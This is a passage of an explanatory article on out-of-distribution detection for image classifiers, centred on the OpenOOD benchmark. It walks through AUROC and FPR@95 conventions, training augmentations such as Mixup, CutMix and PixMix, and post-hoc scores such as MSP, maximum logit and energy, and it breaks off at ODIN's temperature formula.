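# Simple baselines and sophisticated out-of-distribution detectors in the OpenOOD benchmark

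## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it scored?

An ordinary image classifier assigns every image to one of the classes it was trained on, even if the image belongs to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection addresses this by spotting the images that belong to none of the classes. These images are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and the rest are in-distribution (ID).

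CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, of airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. A classifier trained on those ten classes will give a photograph of an apple one of their labels, such as "frog", and may assign that label a high probability. An OOD detector is an extra step that should flag the photograph before anyone relies on the label.

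People usually build out-of-distribution detectors for safety. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a self-driving car that should hand control to the driver when it encounters an object that was not in its training data. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a classifier for certain skin lesions that receives a picture of some other skin condition.

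Researchers have proposed many detectors, and the main attempt to rank them is a benchmark called OpenOOD. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) ran 35 methods from this and neighbouring fields through the same tests, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt those tests on a larger scale. The two versions mostly share their vocabulary, with one exception that affects how to read their results.

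### From an image to a decision

A detector gives each image x an OOD score S(x) and compares it with a threshold λ. If S(x) ≥ λ, the detector flags the image as OOD. Otherwise, it accepts the image as ID and keeps the classifier's label. Flagging every image would catch all the OOD images but make the classifier useless, so the system must both separate known classes from unknown ones and label the known ones correctly.

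Most of the detectors in OpenOOD compute S from numbers that the classifier already produces. A neural network transforms the pixels layer by layer into lists of numbers. The list just before the last layer contains the penultimate-layer features, a compact description of the image. In ResNet-18, the network that OpenOOD trains on CIFAR-10, this list has 512 entries. The last layer computes one weighted sum of the features for each of the ten classes. These sums are the logits, and a larger logit means stronger support for its class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the ten values are positive and add up to one.

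Suppose the apple produces a logit of 3 for "frog" and 0 for each of the other nine classes. Since e³ is about 20.1, the frog probability is 20.1 / (20.1 + 9), or 69%. If the frog logit rises to 5, the probability rises to 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute much of classifiers' false confidence to this fast-growing exponential in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its highest class probability averaged 91%.

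They nonetheless used that same probability to detect OOD images. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is too high on unfamiliar images, but it tends to be higher still on familiar ones, and a detector relies only on that difference. The OOD images in one test were photographs from SUN, a dataset of 397 kinds of scene. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an average MSP of 72% on these photographs, which is too high for unfamiliar images. Even so, in about 95% of pairs of one CIFAR-10 image and one SUN image, the CIFAR-10 image had the higher MSP. MSP can be turned into an OOD score by subtracting it from 1, so that a higher score means an image is more suspicious. The apple with a frog probability of 69% then scores 0.31.

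Each step in this chain discards information. The last layer reduces 512 features to ten logits, and the softmax discards the logits' overall level, because adding the same amount to all ten doesn't change the probabilities. An image of an apple whose logits are all low can therefore have the same MSP as an image of a frog whose logits are all high. This is a reason to compute a detector's score directly from the logits or features, as many alternatives to MSP do.

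### What kind of difference counts

A semantic shift is a change from the training images in the class of thing shown, such as from frogs to apples. A covariate shift is a change in appearance within the same class, caused by blur, a drawing style or a different camera, for example. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that has no bicycle class, while nightfall is a covariate shift for a system trained on every object on the road, but only in daylight.

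If X is an image and Y is its label, covariate shift changes the distribution P(X) but keeps the same set of labels. Semantic shift changes P(Y), and it also changes P(X) because images of new classes have different pixels. This complicates testing, because a detector can succeed on new classes by reacting to a difference in style that accompanies them.

Mainstream OOD detection targets semantic shift. A blurred dog is still a dog, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector that flags it departs from human judgment and discards a prediction the classifier might have got right. But a warning would be useful for the night-time road scene, where performance may well drop, and the 2021 survey accepts that some medical systems should refuse any image that strays from the training conditions. For general image classification, the case for tolerating such changes still seems stronger, because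 the purpose of training a classifier is to have it work on new images.

Ordinary tests leave out altered images of the ID classes, such as the blurred dogs. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) add these images to the ID side, so the detector must accept them along with the usual test images. The OOD side stays the same. They call this setup full-spectrum detection.

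OOD test sets are divided into near-OOD sets, which closely resemble the training images, and far-OOD sets, which resemble them little and are easier to detect. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a photograph of an apple is near-OOD because it is a small image of a single object, much like the frogs and trucks in the training set. A handwritten digit or a close-up of woven cloth is far-OOD. OpenOOD's first version defined near-OOD sets as having only semantic shift and far-OOD sets as also having obvious covariate shift.

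That works for ten classes, but with a thousand varied classes it is much less clear which unknown objects are "near". For ImageNet, the second version groups the test sets by how badly existing detectors do on them, so "near-OOD" roughly means "hard for existing detectors". Two ImageNet test sets, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, moved into the far-OOD group between the 2022 and 2023 versions, so the near-OOD figures from the two versions do not describe the same task.

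### The image sets

Five datasets recur in this literature. CIFAR-10 is the smallest. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes, including apples, mushrooms and pears, with 600 images each. Both come from the same larger pool of tiny web images, so the covariate shift between them is small.

The other three derive from ImageNet, a very large database of labelled photographs. ImageNet-1K, the standard version, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced set of 200 classes that mostly supplies OOD images for CIFAR classifiers. ImageNet-200 has a different selection of 200 classes and serves as a training set. Zhang and colleagues introduced it so that researchers with modest computers could test methods on something larger than CIFAR. Its classes match those of ImageNet-R, a collection of the same objects in altered styles, so it is also useful for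 full-spectrum tests.

The second version of OpenOOD pairs them as follows.

| Training set (ID) | Classes | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
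| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Places365 contains scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet categories outside the standard 1,000. NINCO is much smaller, with 5,879 hand-selected images. Images that belong to the classifier's training classes need to be removed from the outlier sets. For example, a picture of a dog in Tiny ImageNet is not an outlier for a CIFAR-10 classifier, because dogs are one of the CIFAR-10 classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images for this kind of overlap.

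### AUROC and FPR@95

A detector needs a threshold to turn its scores into decisions, and different users will want different thresholds. The standard measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen ID image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) specifies that ties count as half. A detector that guesses gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

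FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the single threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and lower is better. The definition also depends on which images count as positive. The 2022 version of OpenOOD uses ID images as the positives, while the 2023 version uses OOD images.

In an invented example, two detectors, A and B, score five CIFAR-10 images and five images of things outside CIFAR-10's classes.

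| Image | Group | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | ID | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Ship | ID | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Horse | ID | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Frog | ID | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Dog | ID | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Apple | OOD | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Clock | OOD | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Chair | OOD | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Mushroom | OOD | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Lamp | OOD | 0.80 | 0.80 |

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one OOD image and one ID image, in which the OOD image scores higher. There are 25 such pairs here. With detector A, the truck, ship, horse and frog score below all five OOD images, which gives 20 correct pairs. The dog, at 0.60, scores below only the mushroom and the lamp, which adds two. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 88%. Detector B fails on a different image, the apple, but also gets 22 pairs right, so its AUROC is also 88%.

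In the 2023 version, OOD images are the positives. The threshold must catch at least 95% of them, which with five images means all five. Detector A needs a threshold of 0.31 to catch the apple, and it then wrongly flags one of the five ID images, the dog, so its FPR@95 is 20%. Detector B needs a threshold of 0.20 and wrongly flags the horse, the frog and the dog, so its FPR@95 is 60%.

With ID images as the positives, as in the 2022 version, each detector must accept all five ID images. Detector A then needs a threshold just above 0.60, so it also accepts the apple, the clock and the chair, and its FPR@95 is 60%. Detector B can use a threshold just above 0.40 and wrongly accepts only the apple, so its FPR@95 is 20%, which reverses the ranking of the two detectors even though their scores are unchanged.

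AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that swapping the positive class amounts to reversing the sign of every score, and P(S > E) = P(−E > −S). FPR@95 does depend on the choice, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that the 2022 benchmark and the paper that introduced ViM, one of the detectors tested in that benchmark, use the name FPR@95 for different metrics.

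The choice of positive class also determines how the threshold is set. If ID images are the positives, the threshold depends only on ID scores, so a user can set it before seeing any OOD images and keep it for every OOD test set. If OOD images are the positives, the threshold changes with each test set, which is impossible in a deployed system. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried a fixed threshold on ODIN, an early alternative to MSP, with a CIFAR-10 classifier. A threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 4% of the Tiny ImageNet images and 51% of the house numbers in SVHN, even though the AUROC on SVHN was 89.9%. That AUROC is on the border between "good" and "excellent" on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offered but called debatable.

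Both versions of OpenOOD put AUROC first, and it is the only metric unaffected by the differences between their conventions. A "near-OOD AUROC" in the 2023 tables is an average over the test sets in the near-OOD group, so it can hide poor performance on one of them.

### The claims of 2022

Before 2022, readers could seldom tell from two papers which detection method was better. Authors chose their own OOD test sets, and some reported only the sets on which their method did well. On some tests, scores had passed 99%, so further gains meant little. Even authors who used the same test set could resize and prepare the images differently. Some tuned their detectors on the same OOD images they later used for testing. Researchers in open-set recognition, which has essentially the same goal, developed and compared their methods on separate benchmarks.

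OpenOOD's first version was an attempt to end this, and Yang, Wang and colleagues drew three conclusions from it. One was that "simple preprocessing methods can achieve the best score among the benchmark". Preprocessing here means data augmentation, which alters or mixes the training images before the classifier learns from them. They also found that extra training images from outside the known classes seemed unnecessary, or at least needed further study.

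The remaining conclusion was about post-hoc methods, which, like MSP, compute a score from an already trained classifier. The paper's introduction describes them as "generally no worse than methods that require training". Its closing section claims that they "generally outperform" those methods, which requires stronger evidence.

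## What are the simple preprocessing methods, and why might they help?

The "simple preprocessing methods" in the 2022 conclusion are Mixup, CutMix and PixMix. Yang and colleagues list them under data augmentation but call them preprocessing when discussing the results. The term can be confusing because research on OOD detection also uses it for other things.

The 2022 conclusion about simple preprocessing methods is only about augmentation of the training images, but "preprocessing" has other meanings. ODIN, the early alternative to MSP, has an "input preprocessing" step that slightly changes each test image before the classifier scores it. In most of computer vision, preprocessing means resizing and cropping images to fit the network, and Yang and colleagues sometimes use the word that way too. A reader could also take it to cover ReAct and ASH, which reshape the activations (the numbers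 inside the network) before the last layer turns them into logits, but Zhang and colleagues class both as post-hoc methods.

Nearly every image classifier already trains with a little augmentation. On CIFAR, this usually means padding each image, cropping it at random and sometimes flipping it left to right. Mixup, CutMix and PixMix are used in addition to these steps.

### Mixup and CutMix

Mixup blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, take two random training images x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂ and compute

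x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Each label is a list with one entry per class, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The mixing weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. If α is 1, every λ is equally likely. A smaller α favours values near 0 or 1, so one image dominates the blend. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues set α to 1 on CIFAR, but on ImageNet they got better results with values between 0.1 and 0.4.

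Suppose x₁ is a frog, x₂ is a truck and λ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the frog image and 100 in the truck image becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The new label is 0.7 for "frog", 0.3 for "truck" and 0 for the other eight classes.

The classifier then trains on this pair with the usual cross-entropy loss, which multiplies each label entry by the negative logarithm of the predicted probability and sums the results. A prediction of 95% frog and 5% truck gives a loss of 0.7 × 0.051 + 0.3 × 2.996, or about 0.93. A prediction of 70% frog and 30% truck gives about 0.61, the lowest possible loss for this label, so mixup penalises near-certain predictions on blended images.

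Zhang, Cisse and colleagues designed mixup to make a classifier's output change steadily between training images, which they argued would reduce erratic predictions on inputs outside the training set. The method takes only a few lines of code, and it cut one ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-100 from 25.6% to 21.1%. They aimed to improve classification and did not test OOD detection.

CutMix also combines two images and their labels, but it pastes a rectangle from one image into the other. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, write this as

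x̃ = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂

where M is a mask of ones and zeros the size of the image, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere. The label formula is the same as in Mixup, with λ now equal to the share of the area that x₁ keeps. To get that share, the rectangle's width and height are each √(1 − λ) times those of the image. If λ is 0.75, the patch in a 32 by 32 image is 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the area. A frog with a patch of truck then has the label 0.75 "frog" and 0.25 "truck".

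CutMix came partly from Cutout, an older augmentation that blanks out a square of the image so that the classifier can't rely on a single detail. Yun and colleagues considered the blank pixels uninformative and filled the square with part of another image. They also thought Mixup's transparent overlays looked unnatural and confused the classifier about where each object was. Mixing the labels also helps. On CIFAR-100, CutMix reduced a large network's error from 16.45% to 14.47%, but only to 15.89% when the label named just the class with the larger area.

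### PixMix

PixMix mixes training images with pictures that belong to no class and keeps the original labels. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (*PixMix*, 2021) collected 14,230 fractals from the art site DeviantArt and 4,700 feature visualisations from the online collection OpenAI Microscope. A feature visualisation is a synthetic picture that strongly activates one unit of a neural network and often looks like a dense, repeating pattern.

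Fractals were chosen for their structure, in the hope that they would make a classifier more robust than random noise does. They have contours, junctions and patterns at many scales, whereas noise is hard to describe pixel by pixel but has no organisation.

PixMix alters a training image as follows.

1. With probability one half, it applies a standard operation to the image, such as a rotation or a reduction in the number of colour levels.
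2. It picks a number of mixing rounds at random from 0 to k. In the CIFAR experiments k is 4, so the average is two rounds.
3. In each round it picks a second picture, which is either a freshly altered copy of the original image or a picture from the collection, with equal probability.
4. It mixes the two, either by addition or by multiplication, again with equal probability.
5. After the last round, it gives the result the original image's label.

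Additive mixing combines the current image x with a second picture z by computing ax + bz, where a and b are random positive numbers. Multiplicative mixing computes roughly xᵃzᵇ. The weights don't have to add up to one, so the result can be brighter or darker than an ordinary average. If x shows a frog and z is a fractal, a black region of the fractal blackens that part of the frog in multiplicative mixing, but the frog still shows through in additive mixing.

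With these settings, about one image in ten gets only the usual crop and flip, and about three in five contain at least one fractal or feature visualisation.

Mixup trains the classifier to divide its probability between two classes when an image is, for example, half truck, whereas PixMix trains it to still answer "frog" when a frog is covered in fractals. PixMix improved OOD detection, which surprised Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues. One might expect detection to get worse when a classifier learns to give confident answers on strange-looking images.

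### AugMix and four others

The second version of OpenOOD added five more augmentations, of which AugMix is the most elaborate. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) designed AugMix to keep classifiers accurate on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images. A long series of alterations can make an image unrecognisable, so AugMix applies several short series separately and averages the resulting images.

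It starts with three copies of the image and passes each through a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotation or a sideways shift. It then takes a weighted average of the three results, with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to one. Finally, it blends this average with the untouched original:

x_augmix = m·x_orig + (1 − m)(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃)

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the outputs of the three chains, and m is another random number between 0 and 1. If m is 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the final image is 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two shares.

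The full method also changes the loss. AugMix makes two altered versions of each image, and the classifier produces class probabilities for the original and for both versions. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the original plus a penalty for disagreement among the three predictions p₁, p₂ and p₃. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS = ⅓[KL(p₁‖p̄) + KL(p₂‖p̄) + KL(p₃‖p̄)]

where p̄ is the average of the three predictions and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far each prediction is from that average. The penalty is zero when all three predictions agree. A weight sets its importance relative to the cross-entropy.

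On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AugMix lowered one network's error from 27.5% to 10.9%. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues had left out operations that resembled the test corruptions, so the network had not just been trained on them. AugMix adds a loss term, so it fits OpenOOD's definition of a preprocessing method less well than Mixup does. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues dropped the term when they compared AugMix with PixMix, because the term requires at least three times the memory.

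RandAugment applies a few random operations to each image. Earlier automatic methods searched for a good combination of operations using a small network and part of the data. In *RandAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) shrank the search enough to run it on the real task. All operations share a single strength setting and are equally likely (*An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies*, 2021). The only other setting is the number of operations per image, and a simple grid search is enough to choose both settings, according to *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022).

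StyleAugment applies other styles to training images, which changes their textures but keeps the objects' shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues introduced it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) to get classifiers to rely more on shape.

DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020), distorts each image by passing it through a second neural network that has been deliberately damaged. Undamaged, this network would return an image similar to its input, as one built for image compression does. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) gives two examples of such damage: reversing the sign of weights and randomly dropping parts of the signal.

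RegMixup trains on ordinary images and Mixup images together. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, minimise

CE(p(x₁), y₁) + η·CE(p(x̃), ỹ)

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, p(x) is the classifier's prediction for an image x, and η is usually 1. With the ordinary images in the loss, they could use much stronger blends. Their best α was 10 or 20, which puts λ near 0.5, whereas plain Mixup usually works best with α around 0.2.

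### The PixMix paper's own tests

Before OpenOOD existed, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues tested OOD detection, which they call anomaly detection, on seven OOD test sets. The three synthetic sets contained computer-generated blobs and two kinds of random noise. The other four were Textures, the house numbers of SVHN, and two collections of scene photographs, LSUN and Places69.

They also compared PixMix with Outlier Exposure, the strongest method they knew of at the time. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about outlier data, a large and varied set of images from outside the training classes. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven test sets, in percent.

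| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual crop and flip | 91.9 | 77.7 | 79.7 |
| Mixup | 88.2 | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| CutMix | 92.0 | 74.4 | 78.4 |
| AugMix, without the extra loss term | 89.2 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| PixMix | 97.0 | 89.3 | 85.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.4 | 90.3 | not tested |

PixMix came within about 1.5 points of Outlier Exposure on both CIFAR datasets. Mixup and CutMix, the other two methods that OpenOOD later called simple preprocessing, did much worse. Mixup lowered AUROC on all three datasets, and CutMix lowered it on two and barely changed it on the third.

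Yun and colleagues, by contrast, had found that CutMix improves detection. They trained a larger network on CIFAR-100 and averaged over a different group of seven OOD sets, which included random noise. CutMix raised AUROC from 87.3% to 94.4%, while Mixup lowered it to 49.3%, about the level of guessing. Mixup hurt detection in both papers, but CutMix helped only in this one. Either the networks or the test sets could be responsible, since both differed.

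Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues also ran an experiment with Places365 as the training set. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 already trained on it for ten more epochs (passes through the data), using either PixMix or Outlier Exposure. The average across test sets was 64.2% for the original network, 87.6% with PixMix and 89.2% with Outlier Exposure. They described the PixMix result as near the state of the art, but the results for the individual test sets look less impressive.

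| OOD test set | Original network | PixMix | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| Rademacher noise (two pixel values) | 47.7 | 100.0 | 90.2 |
| Blobs | 41.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 80.3 | 91.4 |
| SVHN | 96.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet | 63.0 | 71.5 | 86.5 |
| Places69 | 61.5 | 62.3 | 63.1 |

PixMix detects every kind of synthetic image perfectly, which raises its average. Over the four sets of real photographs alone, the averages are about 72% for the original network, 78% for PixMix and 85% for Outlier Exposure, so PixMix's gap to Outlier Exposure grows from less than two points over all the sets to about seven. Neither method helped much with Places69, which is the closest thing here to a near-OOD set because it contains scenes from 69 categories that Places365 lacks.

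These experiments show that PixMix can greatly improve detection of images that look nothing like the training data. They are much weaker evidence that it helps detect new classes that resemble the training data. OpenOOD's near-OOD tests were harder and more relevant for that question.

### How simple is PixMix?

PixMix is simple in some ways. It doesn't change the network's architecture or loss function, adds no computation at test time and needs little tuning. When Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues varied the maximum number of mixing rounds and the mixing strength, the error on CIFAR-100 stayed between 19.7% and 20.3%.

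But it requires training, so it can't help someone who has a finished classifier and no means of retraining it. In the 2022 benchmark's timings on CIFAR-100, PixMix took 4,537 seconds and MSP took 77. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the MSP figure excludes the time needed to train the classifier. Some special training methods were quicker than PixMix. For example, G-ODIN, which changes how the classifier computes its probabilities, took 2,780 seconds.

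PixMix trains on almost 19,000 fractals and feature visualisations from outside the training classes. Outlier Exposure also uses outside images, but it presents each one by itself and rewards the classifier for being uncertain. PixMix instead blends the outside image into a training image, such as a frog, and rewards the answer "frog", so nobody has to label the fractals as outliers. Still, comparing PixMix with a method that trains only on CIFAR images is not quite fair, because PixMix uses extra data.

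Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues tested how much the outside pictures contribute to PixMix. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training reached an AUROC of 77.7% and full PixMix reached 89.3%. A version that mixed each image only with altered copies of itself reached 86.5%, so about three quarters of the improvement came without any outside pictures. The choice of pictures also mattered. Mixing in photographs from a collection of 300,000 internet images gave 86.2%, no better than using no outside pictures, and mixing in computer-generated patterns of overlapping squares gave only 81.8%.

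The feature visualisations come from other trained networks, so they might pass on some of what those networks had learned. To check this on ImageNet, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues used only visualisations from a network with the same architecture and training data as the one they were training. AUROC was 85.1%, close to the 85.7% of full PixMix, so knowledge passed on from other networks doesn't seem to explain the result.

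PixMix is a modest addition for someone who is about to train a classifier anyway. But it isn't really a simple baseline in the same sense as MSP, which takes one line of code on any existing classifier.

### Why might altered training images help?

Most of these augmentations were meant to improve accuracy or robustness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any benefit for OOD detection has to do with spurious features, which go along with a class in the training images but have no connection to what the class means. An example is a fine pixel pattern that happens to be common in pictures of frogs. A classifier that relies on this pattern may confidently label any image containing it "frog", including images of things that weren't in the training data.

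Augmentation changes many superficial details of an image while the label stays the same. Spurious features then predict the label less reliably during training, so the classifier should rely more on the object's own features. An OOD image would contain fewer of those features, so it would activate the network less and be easier to separate from ID images. Zhang and colleagues offer this only as a potential explanation and did not measure which features their classifiers used.

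Some evidence supports the first half of the argument. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues gave a standard ImageNet classifier a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. It put 64% of its probability on "Indian elephant". A picture of elephant skin alone, with no animal in it, got 81%. Such a classifier could easily be overconfident about the close-ups in the Textures test set. The same architecture relied on shape instead after training on restyled images, so augmentation can change which features a classifier uses. (Texture is not a perfect example of a spurious feature, since elephants really do have elephant skin.)

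It is less clear whether this shift improves OOD detection. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues found that training on restyled images raised AUROC on ImageNet from 79.7% to 84.8%, which fits the explanation. In the larger OpenOOD benchmark, however, StyleAugment lowered the near-OOD AUROC of MSP on ImageNet-200 from 83.3% to 81.0%, and also lowered its far-OOD AUROC. StyleAugment is the augmentation aimed most directly at a superficial feature, so these results suggest that relying less on such features is not enough to improve detection.

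Other results in the PixMix paper also fit the explanation poorly. AugMix cut the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by more than half, which suggests that the classifier depended less on superficial details, yet its AUROC for OOD detection fell from 91.9% to 89.2%. Two versions of DeepAugment, which distort images with different networks, both made ImageNet classifiers more robust to corruption, but one raised AUROC from 79.7% to 84.8% and the other lowered it to 71.7%.

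Mixup is the clearest problem, and Pinto and colleagues explain its failure differently. A network trained with Mixup almost never receives an unblended image, because λ is almost never exactly 0 or 1. It therefore learns to spread its probability over several classes for every input, even an unblended photograph of a frog. The ID images then look nearly as uncertain as the OOD images, and a score based on uncertainty can't separate them.

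To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and blended 1,000 pairs of images from different classes in 20 proportions each. They then measured the entropy of the predictions, which is high when the probability is spread across classes. Ordinary training gave low entropy for almost all blends. Mixup gave high entropy almost everywhere, even near the unblended images. RegMixup gave low entropy for images close to the originals and high entropy for blends in between, which is the pattern needed for detection.

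The detection results followed the same pattern.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1 | 76.6 | 88.6 | 86.4 | 96.0 |
| Mixup | 97.0 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| RegMixup | 97.5 | 83.1 | 89.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 |

Mixup improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images but made detection worse on all three OOD sets. RegMixup, which uses the same kind of blend with a different loss and stronger mixing, improved both accuracy and detection. The variety of the training images can't explain this difference by itself, and how the classifier learns to distribute its confidence seems to matter at least as much. Pinto and colleagues argue that a heavy blend of two images resembles an OOD image, so RegMixup gives the network some training in making uncertain predictions.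 This explanation can't apply to PixMix, which never trains the network to be uncertain.

Augmentation may help simply by making the classifier more accurate, since more accurate classifiers may be better at spotting unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues tested six augmentations and ordinary training on ImageNet-200. Ranking those seven classifiers by accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by the near-OOD AUROC of MSP, with only RandAugment and ordinary training changing places. But accuracy can't explain PixMix's results on CIFAR-100, where the PixMix and CutMix classifiers had the same error rate, 20.3%, but the AUROC was 89.3% for PixMix and 74.4% for CutMix.

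## How do post-hoc scores and special training methods work?

Post-hoc methods work on an already trained classifier and, unlike augmentation, don't change how it is trained. Training methods change the classifier's loss, architecture or training task, and some also use outlier data.

Researchers call so many detectors "simple" that the word hardly distinguishes them, so it is more useful to rank detectors by how much work they take to use. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorts them into scores, training-based methods and methods with outlier exposure, which roughly runs from least work to most. Scores need finer divisions because they range from one line of arithmetic to a search through every training image. Those that take the least work do arithmetic on the classifier's outputs. Others compare an image with stored features of the training images,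 or edit the network's activations before the last layer uses them. Changing how the classifier is trained takes more work than any of these scores, and outlier exposure also requires outlier data.

### Arithmetic on the outputs

Let z₁ to z_K be an image's logits for the K known classes. Three scores need nothing else:

MSP score = 1 − max_k [exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)]

maximum logit score = −max_k z_k

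energy score = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The logarithm is natural. In all three formulas, a higher value indicates that an image is more likely to be out-of-distribution, although many of the original papers use the opposite sign.

Suppose a classifier can label images only as dog, cat or truck. Image A shows a dog that looks a little like a cat, and its logits are 8, 7 and 0. Image B shows an apple, and its logits are 4, 0 and 0.

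| Score | A: dog (8, 7, 0) | B: apple (4, 0, 0) | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.27 | 0.04 | the dog |
| Maximum logit | −8 | −4 | the apple |
| Energy | −8.31 | −4.04 | the apple |

MSP gets this pair wrong because the softmax splits probability between the dog's two high logits, while the apple has no other logit close to its modest 4. The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which is higher for the dog. The other two scores use that level.

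In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed the maximum logit because large datasets have many classes that look alike. A classifier often spreads its probability over several of these classes even when the image is familiar. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, the two scores performed almost equally, with an AUROC of 90.1% for MSP and 90.2% for the maximum logit. For a classifier trained on Places365, average AUROC rose from 76.0% with MSP to 85.8% with the maximum logit. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On Places69 scenes, it rose only from 61% to 64%.

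*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score and showed how it relates to MSP. The logarithm of the highest class probability equals the energy plus the maximum logit. For the dog, this sum is −8.31 + 8 = −0.31, which gives a highest probability of e^−0.31 ≈ 0.73. Familiar images tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so the two partly cancel in MSP. In one real example, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number from SVHN had highest probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

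Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks the probability density of images, so images with high energy are rare under the training distribution. This argument is less convincing than the arithmetic, because adding the same amount to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its cross-entropy loss. Ordinary training therefore does not directly tie energy to density. The results are also mixed. On CIFAR-10, energy cut the average FPR@95 over six OOD sets from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on Textures and SVHN.

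Energy and the maximum logit usually rank images similarly. The sum inside the logarithm is at least its largest term and at most K times that term, where K is the number of classes, so the two scores differ by at most log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. They can rank two images differently when one has many more logits near its maximum than the other.

Researchers still disagree about how much to use the lower logits. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) combined the maximum logit with selected other high logits and reported a 6.73% lower FPR@95 on ImageNet-1K. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) prefers a softmax score to the maximum logit because the softmax uses all the logits. This preference is for a score designed for CLIP, a model that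 labels images by matching them with text, so it does not necessarily contradict the results for ordinary classifiers.

ODIN keeps MSP's formula but changes what goes into it. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divide every logit by a temperature T and slightly alter the test image:

p_k(x; T) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

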